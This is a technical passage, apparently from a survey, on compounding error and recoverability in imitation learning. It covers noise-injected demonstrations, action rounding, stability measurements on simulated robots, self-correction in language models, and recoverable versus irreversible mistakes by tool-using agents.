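The result for blocks requires the uncontrolled system to be stable, whereas this one requires the system to be stable under the expert. The dynamics, the expert and the clone must also be smooth. If half of the demonstrations contain pushes of size up to σ, the total squared deviation is at most of the order of T/σ² times the squared action error on the combined data. This bound requires σ to be below a limit set by the smoothness. Under a further mild condition on the errors, the factor of T applies only to a term that becomes negligible with enough data.

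Random pushes work because they affect the system through the actions, as the clone's mistakes do. They therefore cause the largest deviations in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest, which is where the clone most needs examples. It needs few examples in directions that pushes hardly affect, because its mistakes hardly affect them either.

The recorded actions must leave out the pushes, or the clone learns to imitate noise. On HalfCheetah, with pushes of about 0.4 on an action scale from −1 to 1, a clone trained on the pushed actions failed badly, while recording the intended actions improved performance. Some demonstrations must also be free of pushes, because pushes shift the expert's average path when the dynamics are nonlinear. A clone trained only on perturbed demonstrations can therefore have an error that no amount of data removes.

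On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger, although the expert never saw the clone's states. However, the expert has to perform the task while noise pushes it around, which is risky near a drop. Zhang and colleagues note that equal noise in every direction may also not suit tasks that need great dexterity.

### Rounding actions to a finite list

Another solution is to make the actions discrete. Many robot models based on language-model architectures divide the range of each action component into bins and predict which bin the expert's action falls into. A clone can then match the expert's rounded action exactly, so training with the log loss works as it does for discrete actions. However, rounding introduces an error ε_q, which more demonstrations do not reduce.

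Cao and Xie analyze how this error grows with T. They assume that the system is exponentially incrementally stable around the expert's episodes, and that the clone's action distributions in two nearby states overlap, with any difference at most proportional to the distance. If the rounded expert is stochastic and belongs to the policy class, the gap is with high probability at most of the order of

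T√(log|Π|/n) + T²ε_q.

The first term is the bound for stochastic experts from the previous section. The second comes from the rounding error. Stability keeps the deviation this error causes to order ε_q, and the overlap condition then keeps the chance of choosing a different action to order ε_q per step. Over the episode, that chance is of order Tε_q, and one different action can worsen performance by up to T. The resulting T²ε_q term is the quadratic bound with the rounding error in place of the error rate. To keep this term fixed when T doubles, the bins have to be four times as fine.

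A deterministic expert with continuous actions cannot satisfy the overlap condition unless its action hardly ever changes. Cao and Xie therefore use a weaker condition that ignores small differences between actions. When rounding has the same error bound for every possible action, as it does with bins, the T² term disappears if the expert's action changes slowly enough with the state. The remaining error from rounding is linear in T when the effect of rounding on the state is proportional to ε_q.

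Some models instead learn their list of actions from the demonstrations. The rounding error can then be small on average over the expert's states but large elsewhere. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth, deterministic expert in which this rounding loses a constant share of the reward at every step, even with unlimited data. Small rounding errors take the policy to states where the learned list represents the right action poorly.

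The same paper also proposes a method that doesn't need the overlap condition. It learns a model of how the state changes, simulates a whole episode from the observed starting state, and then executes the simulated actions without looking at the real state. The performance lost to rounding falls to Tε_q, which matches a lower bound. Because the method executes the whole episode as one block of actions, it also depends on stability, and the learned model must be accurate over T steps.

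### Distances and costs

These conditions limit learner recoverability in different ways.

| Approach | What must be stable | Effect on learner recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | The system under the clone | Bounded by assumption |
| Blocks of actions | The uncontrolled system | Bounded, because deviations fade while the clone is not responding |
| Perturbed demonstrations | The system under the expert | Bounded near the expert's path, where the clone learns the expert's corrections |
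| Rounded actions | The system around the expert's episodes | One different action may still cost up to T, but the overlap condition makes it unlikely |

Stability measures distances between states, while recoverability measures costs, so neither implies the other in general. A deviation that never shrinks may add no cost, as on the parallel road. Conversely, if the cost jumps to 1 at the edge of the lane, a clone one millimeter over the line incurs the full cost, however quickly the deviation shrinks. Simchowitz and colleagues exclude such jumps from their bounds by assuming that costs change gradually.

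Stability near the expert's path also doesn't guarantee recovery from larger deviations, because there may be a drop a meter away. Cao and Xie allow for this by requiring stability only while the clone's actions stay within a certain distance of the expert's. Random disturbances may still carry the system out of the stable region, with probability at most δ by any given step. Their bound includes a T²δ term for this, and another term of T times the probability that rounding pushes an action outside the allowed distance. Outside the stable region, they again assume that a mistake can ruin the rest of the episode.

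## Can recoverability be measured in real tasks?

Researchers have measured parts of recoverability by pushing simulated robots off course, training models to predict whether a policy will recover, and using expert corrections to find out how much compounding error matters. None of these methods measures the constant u itself, because each replaces the expert, the cost or both with something easier to observe.

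### What demonstrations leave out

To find u, a researcher needs to see mistakes, the expert taking over after them, and the resulting cost. Demonstrations normally contain none of these. If LOOP and UNICYCLE both start in s1, their demonstrations are identical, because the expert plays a1 in s1 at every step. But u is 1 in LOOP and about T in UNICYCLE, so a researcher could not find u from these demonstrations, however many there were.

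A researcher with a simulator and an expert to query can measure the cost of individual mistakes, but a sample of them can easily miss the worst one. On the 3,000-step drive where one mistake in 10,000 happens at a gap in the guardrail, a sample of 1,000 mistakes misses the gap about 90% of the time. The researcher would then estimate u as 3, the cost of an ordinary mistake, instead of 3,000. The estimate of the average cost, ū, would be much closer, at most 3 while the true value is at most 3.3.

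### Pushing a robot off its path

A cheaper experiment drops the expert and the cost, and measures only whether a small action error grows. Goyal ran it on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, at thousands of states per task:

1. Put the simulator in a state from a demonstration or from a run of the trained policy.
2. Add random noise to the part of the next action that moves the robot's hand. The size of the noise matches the policy's typical action error on held-out demonstrations.
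3. Continue in one of two ways. In the open-loop version, the simulator replays the remaining actions unchanged. In the replanning version, the policy observes the new state and chooses again at every step.
4. Measure the distance between the disturbed run and an undisturbed one over the next 24 steps, and fit a constant rate of growth or decay.
5. Repeat with eight random pushes and average the rates.

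In the replanning version, the disturbed and undisturbed runs use the same random draws, so the policy's randomness does not contribute to the distance. Goyal calls a state stable if the fitted rate would at least halve the distance over the window, and unstable if it would at least double it, provided the sign of the rate is clear across the eight pushes. All other states count as unresolved.

The table shows the open-loop results for demonstrated states in four of the tasks. The 8-step columns give fits to only the first eight steps of the same runs.

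| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Hang up a tool | 1.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
| Coffee | 5.5% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 42.0% |
| Open a cabinet | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 74.4% |

With the 24-step window, the stable share was at most 5.5% in every task, whether the states came from demonstrations or from the policy. Loosening the criterion from a twofold to a 1.5-fold change raised the highest stable share to 12.5%. Stable states were therefore rare across these settings, but the share of unstable states depended on the settings used. The distance usually grew quickly for a few steps and then levelled off, so a short window mostly captures the growth.

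Replanning did not help much. When the policy could respond to the push, only 3 to 88 states per task were stable, and hundreds were not. Where the open-loop error grew, replanning often stopped the measurable growth but almost never made the error shrink.

An error that grows briefly and then persists resembles that of the clone with λ = 1 on the sloping road, whose summed deviation grew quadratically. But each of Goyal's runs contained only one push, and he points out that the measurements do not show whether errors from successive decisions add up.

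The experiment also does not measure the quantity that corresponds to u. Goyal measured the stability of the uncontrolled system and of the system under the clone, but he assumed that the system under the expert is stable, because a human demonstrator sees an error and corrects it. Distance is also a poor guide to cost in some tasks, since a hand one centimeter off its path may still pick up the object. The pushes changed only where the hand moved, so the experiment did not test mistakes such as opening the gripper too early, which can drop the object out of reach.

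### Predicting whether a policy will return

A real robot has no simulator to restart, so it would have to judge stability from its observations. Goyal trained a network to predict the stability labels from camera images and the robot's joint readings. He scored it by AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen unstable state above a randomly chosen stable one (0.5 is chance). For open-loop labels on demonstrated and policy-visited states, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 wherever there were enough stable states to test.

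Predicting the rate itself was harder. The network's error was only a tenth to a quarter lower than the error from always guessing the median, and on one task it was no lower. Predictions of what happens under replanning were even less reliable, partly because the outcome depends on how the policy reacts to the push.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, estimate recoverability without a simulator or an expert on call. Their learner trains mostly inside a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The main policy avoids states where the world model is uncertain, so its own data never improves the model there. A second policy, the explorer, collects data from uncertain states, but only those from which the main policy could still return. To score a state at the end of one of the explorer's imagined runs, the method does the following:

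1. The world model simulates five steps of the main policy from that state, always taking the policy's most likely action.
2. At each of the last three steps, a discriminator rates how much the behavior resembles the expert's.
3. The method subtracts the main policy's running average rating and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.
4. The highest of the three numbers is the recoverability score.

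A score above 0.5 means that within five imagined steps, the main policy behaves more like the expert than it does on average. Looking several steps ahead matters because a state can resemble the expert's and still lead into a wall. A version that scored only the state itself did worse.

Chen and colleagues tested the score in PointMaze, where a point has to find its way through a maze. They ran the main policy from the scored states and checked whether it came back close to the expert's path within 15 real steps. The score correlated strongly with whether the policy came back. Longer imagined rollouts made the score more accurate and brought it closer to an oracle that uses true distances to the expert's path. The correlation was much weaker for a policy trained with CMIL, an earlier method without the explorer, so the score's accuracy depends on how its components were trained.

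The score also helped choose where to collect data. The main policy succeeded in 100% of PointMaze runs, compared with 41% for CMIL, averaged over three training runs. Results varied across the eight tasks, and CMIL did slightly better on one of them, pressing a handle (75% against 70%). Removing the score but keeping the explorer lowered later performance, most clearly in PointMaze and on a simulated walking robot.

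Because the main policy acts after the deviation, the score is closer to learner recoverability than to u. It measures resemblance to the expert instead of cost, so a car on an equally good parallel road would get a low score. The world model is also least accurate far from its training data, where a recoverability estimate would be most useful. Chen and colleagues name this as an area for improvement.

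A third option is to estimate reversibility from the order of events. If recordings often show state A before state B and never the reverse, the step from A to B may be irreversible. Demonstrations are poor data for this because they usually run in one direction. If an expert opens a drawer and never closes it, opening the drawer would look permanent. Many tasks also require irreversible steps, such as dispensing a pill, so the estimate would still need to be combined with a measure of how bad each step is.

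### Correcting errors to find out what they caused

Researchers can also reduce compounding error and see what changes. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* to find out why many robot policies work best when they execute a block of actions before observing again. If blocks help mainly by limiting compounding error, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a policy with less compounding error should do best with shorter blocks.

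The simulated robot had to pick up a table leg, insert it into the table top and screw it in. Zeng and colleagues wrote two expert programs. The first chose its actions using only the current and previous states, and the clone also received the last two camera frames. The second added behaviors that depend on hidden information, such as pausing for a set number of steps or repeating an alignment movement a set number of times. The clones learned from 200 demonstrations.

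The intervention was HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the expert takes control during an episode instead of labelling states afterwards. For each failed episode, a person marked the step at which the expert should have taken over, the simulator went back to that step, and the expert finished the task. Each of three rounds added 40 of these corrections to the training data and retrained the clone. This procedure was run separately for each of five block lengths from 1 to 15.

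The best block length did not noticeably change for the expert with hidden habits, and it moved slightly toward shorter blocks for the simpler expert. It also changed little between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, but with 100, even the clone of the simpler expert did best with blocks of four actions. In this task, compounding error mattered most when data was scarce.

The corrections fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, but clones of the second expert still lined up the leg repeatedly without inserting it. The expert had often visited these states, but two frames of history don't show how many times the robot has already tried. The corrections came from the same expert and had the same ambiguity. Learner recoverability would be poor here because repeated alignment can use up the rest of the episode, but covariate shift is not the main cause. More memory helped much more than the corrections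 did. With human demonstrations and 16 or 20 frames of history, the best block length fell to one or two.

But the best block length is only an indirect measure of compounding error. Corrections that helped equally at every length would leave the best length unchanged, even if they removed much of the compounding. Zeng and colleagues also tested the intervention on only one simulated task. Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result points the other way, because longer blocks helped there even though the expert was deterministic and the clone could observe everything the expert used. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small amount of training data or the expert's success rate of about 70% could explain this.

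HG-DAgger also comes close to the experiment that defines u, since the expert takes over after the clone's mistake. How often the expert still succeeds after taking over, and how long it takes, would be a sample of how much harm mistakes do under expert control. The sample would probably understate that harm, because people tend to take over while the task can still be saved.

### Why flat regret is not evidence of recovery

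Foster and colleagues found that the gap did not grow with T on Walker2d (a simulated two-legged robot) or BeamRider (an Atari game) when they fixed the number of demonstrations and normalized total reward so that it did not depend on T. On BeamRider, the gap fell slightly.

If the normalized gap stays flat as T grows, the gap in unscaled rewards grows linearly with T. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that the gap must grow quadratically in practice when cloning from a fixed number of demonstrations. They do not show that the robot recovers from a stumble, because the theory that predicted the flat curve treats every departure from the expert as a total loss and so predicts the same curve for CLIFF. In the standard version of Walker2d, a fall ends the episode.

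Easy recovery should make the normalized gap fall as episodes get longer. Suppose a clone departs from the expert in 2% of episodes, regardless of episode length T. If each departure loses half the episode on average, the normalized gap is 1% at any T. If the clone loses only five steps before recovering, the gap is 0.1% at T = 100 and 0.01% at T = 1,000. The slight improvement on BeamRider is consistent with some recovery, but longer demonstrations may also have taught the clone more. The calculation applies only loosely to Walker2d, where actions are continuous and the clone departs a little at every step.

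Pushing the robot in the middle of a run and checking whether it regains its stride would test recovery more directly.

### Can a language model take back an error?

Recovery works differently in text because a language model normally cannot delete tokens it has already written. In Foster and colleagues' bracket-completion task, a closing bracket of the wrong kind is a trap in the strict sense, because nothing written after it can make the string valid.

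The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that errors of this kind doom long outputs in general. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) illustrates the argument with a 1% chance of error per token, which gives a 100-token answer a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being entirely correct. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%.

The argument assumes that every token has about the same chance of error, that this chance does not depend on the other tokens, and that one error ruins the whole answer with no possibility of repair. CLIFF is based on the third assumption, and the two-state model shows how much the conclusion depends on it. In all four cases in the table, a token that can go wrong does so with probability 1%. The second column gives the chance that the text is on track at its last token, and the others give the chance that no error has happened.

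| Length in tokens | No repair | 10% chance of repair at each later token | No repair, errors only at ten key tokens | No repair, errors only at every tenth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 90% | 37% |

The last two columns illustrate the main argument of *Beyond Exponential Decay*, that errors concentrate in a small share of tokens. These key tokens, which resemble the critical states of a driving task, carry long-range dependencies and keep the text coherent. Grammar and the growing context constrain the other tokens so tightly that their error rate approaches zero.

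Even if errors are concentrated in key tokens, LeCun's argument can still hold, because the number of key tokens may grow with length. In the paper's model, if that number grows in proportion to length, the chance of success still falls exponentially, only more slowly. The model multiplies the success probabilities of all tokens, so it does not account for repairing errors.

The paper also notes that language models routinely revise earlier statements in the middle of an answer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues instead that a model cannot roll back an early local error by itself and that the error may spread through the rest of its reasoning. It therefore proposes correcting whole segments of text. The two positions partly concern different ways of counting errors. A wrong token stays in the text, but a later sentence can withdraw the claim, so a corrected mistake adds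 only a few tokens if only the final answer is scored. If every token is scored, as in the bracket task, the mistake still counts as an error.

Evidence is mixed on whether models correct themselves when they have the chance. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that large language models reliably fix an error when it comes from someone else but fail to fix the identical error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could make the correction but usually did not start it. They resemble a clone that has the right action available in s2 but does not choose it.

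The paper's explanation resembles the stability condition for continuous actions. The paper defines an operator that carries an error from one generation step to the next, and claims that the blind spot appears exactly when the operator's spectral radius, which governs the error's long-run growth, is at least one. Its predictions matched the blind-spot rates measured on four models with a root mean square error of 3.2%.

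*Reviser* (2026) comes closer to measuring a return probability. It trained small language models that can delete tokens, then planted wrong tokens in their text. When the planted token was a copy of a nearby one, the models deleted it with probability about 0.8 if the same token appeared among the four to its left, and about 0.3 otherwise. A model without this training deleted none. The models also edited their own text, and 93–97% of outputs contained at least one deletion.

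Those deletions mostly removed improbable tokens. The median probability of a deleted token under GPT-2 small, a separate model, was 0.002, compared with 0.085 for tokens the models kept. The replacement was more probable than the original in about 70% of cases. *Reviser* describes this as local clean-up, not evidence of better text, because an improbable token is easy to improve on. The corrections also did not make the final texts less repetitive. A model that reliably recovers from obvious slips may therefore still be unable to recover from an early error in an argument, where each later sentence looks plausible.

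The procedure that generates text can also correct errors in it. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that goes back and resamples earlier tokens given the tokens that came after them. A token is easier to predict when the model also sees the text after it, and seeing more of that text helps further. Under certain conditions, this method has a lower overall error than ordinary generation, but it takes more compute.

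### Agents that change things

An agent that calls software tools can make both recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes within one task. A failed search changes nothing and usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again. Deleting a file that has no backup or emailing the wrong person can't be undone, and the tool may report success.

*Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from Tau2, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change orders or bookings. In the first, the agent looks up a customer by email and is told that no such user exists. It then asks for a name and ZIP code, finds the account and carries on, so the mistake adds one exchange to the conversation.

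In the second, a customer wants a new delivery address and a change to the items in the same order. One agent has the right address but edits the items first. The edit changes the order's status, which blocks the address update, and the agent fails the task. Checking each call individually would not catch the mistake, because the edit was valid and ran without an error. Another agent updates the address while the order is still pending, then edits the items and succeeds. As with the missed ferry, the mistake is irreversible only because of what the agent still had to do.

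Few recordings of successful work teach recovery. Hu and colleagues found that only 10.0% of 34,772 candidate recordings contained a usable decision after a genuine error. They therefore built tasks in which the software would reject a call, and had a teacher model carry them out. The learner sees the failed call and its error message but is trained to reproduce only the steps that follow. Similarly, in the perturbed robot demonstrations, the learner sees the effects of a push but copies only the expert's intended action. The method also checks that required steps happen in the right order, which the address example needed.

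After this training, Qwen3 models of five sizes improved their average score on three tool-use benchmarks by 16.9 to 29.8 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on Tau2 rose from 25% to 74%. Recovery is one part of the method that produced these gains. In a separate comparison, adding the purpose-built tasks raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 3.6 points, but it also added training data, and each result came from a single run. The added tasks included both tasks with a recovery and other tasks the original data lacked, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

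Benchmarks like Tau2 count a task as passed or failed, so their scores combine mistakes the agent could have undone with mistakes it could not. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls and gets each one wrong with probability 2%. If all 20 are searches it can repeat, it needs about 0.4 extra calls on average. If three are irreversible, it fails about 6% of the time, and if all 20 are, it fails 33% of the time. Making a task longer therefore adds little risk if the extra calls are searches, but more if they are deletions or messages.

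Training on recovery cannot help after an irreversible call, so the agent has to avoid the mistake. In customer service, it can ask the user to confirm each change before making it, which is a way of consulting the expert. The user can catch a wrong item or address but may not know that one edit will block another.

Software agents may also be the easiest place to measure u directly. A researcher can copy the database behind a benchmark before every call, wait for the learner to make a mistake, and have a stronger agent finish the task twice, once from the copy made before the mistake and once from the copy made after it. The difference between the two results shows how much the mistake worsens the outcome when an expert takes over. The method works only for changes that restoring a copy can undo, so it can't be used for an email that a real person has already read.
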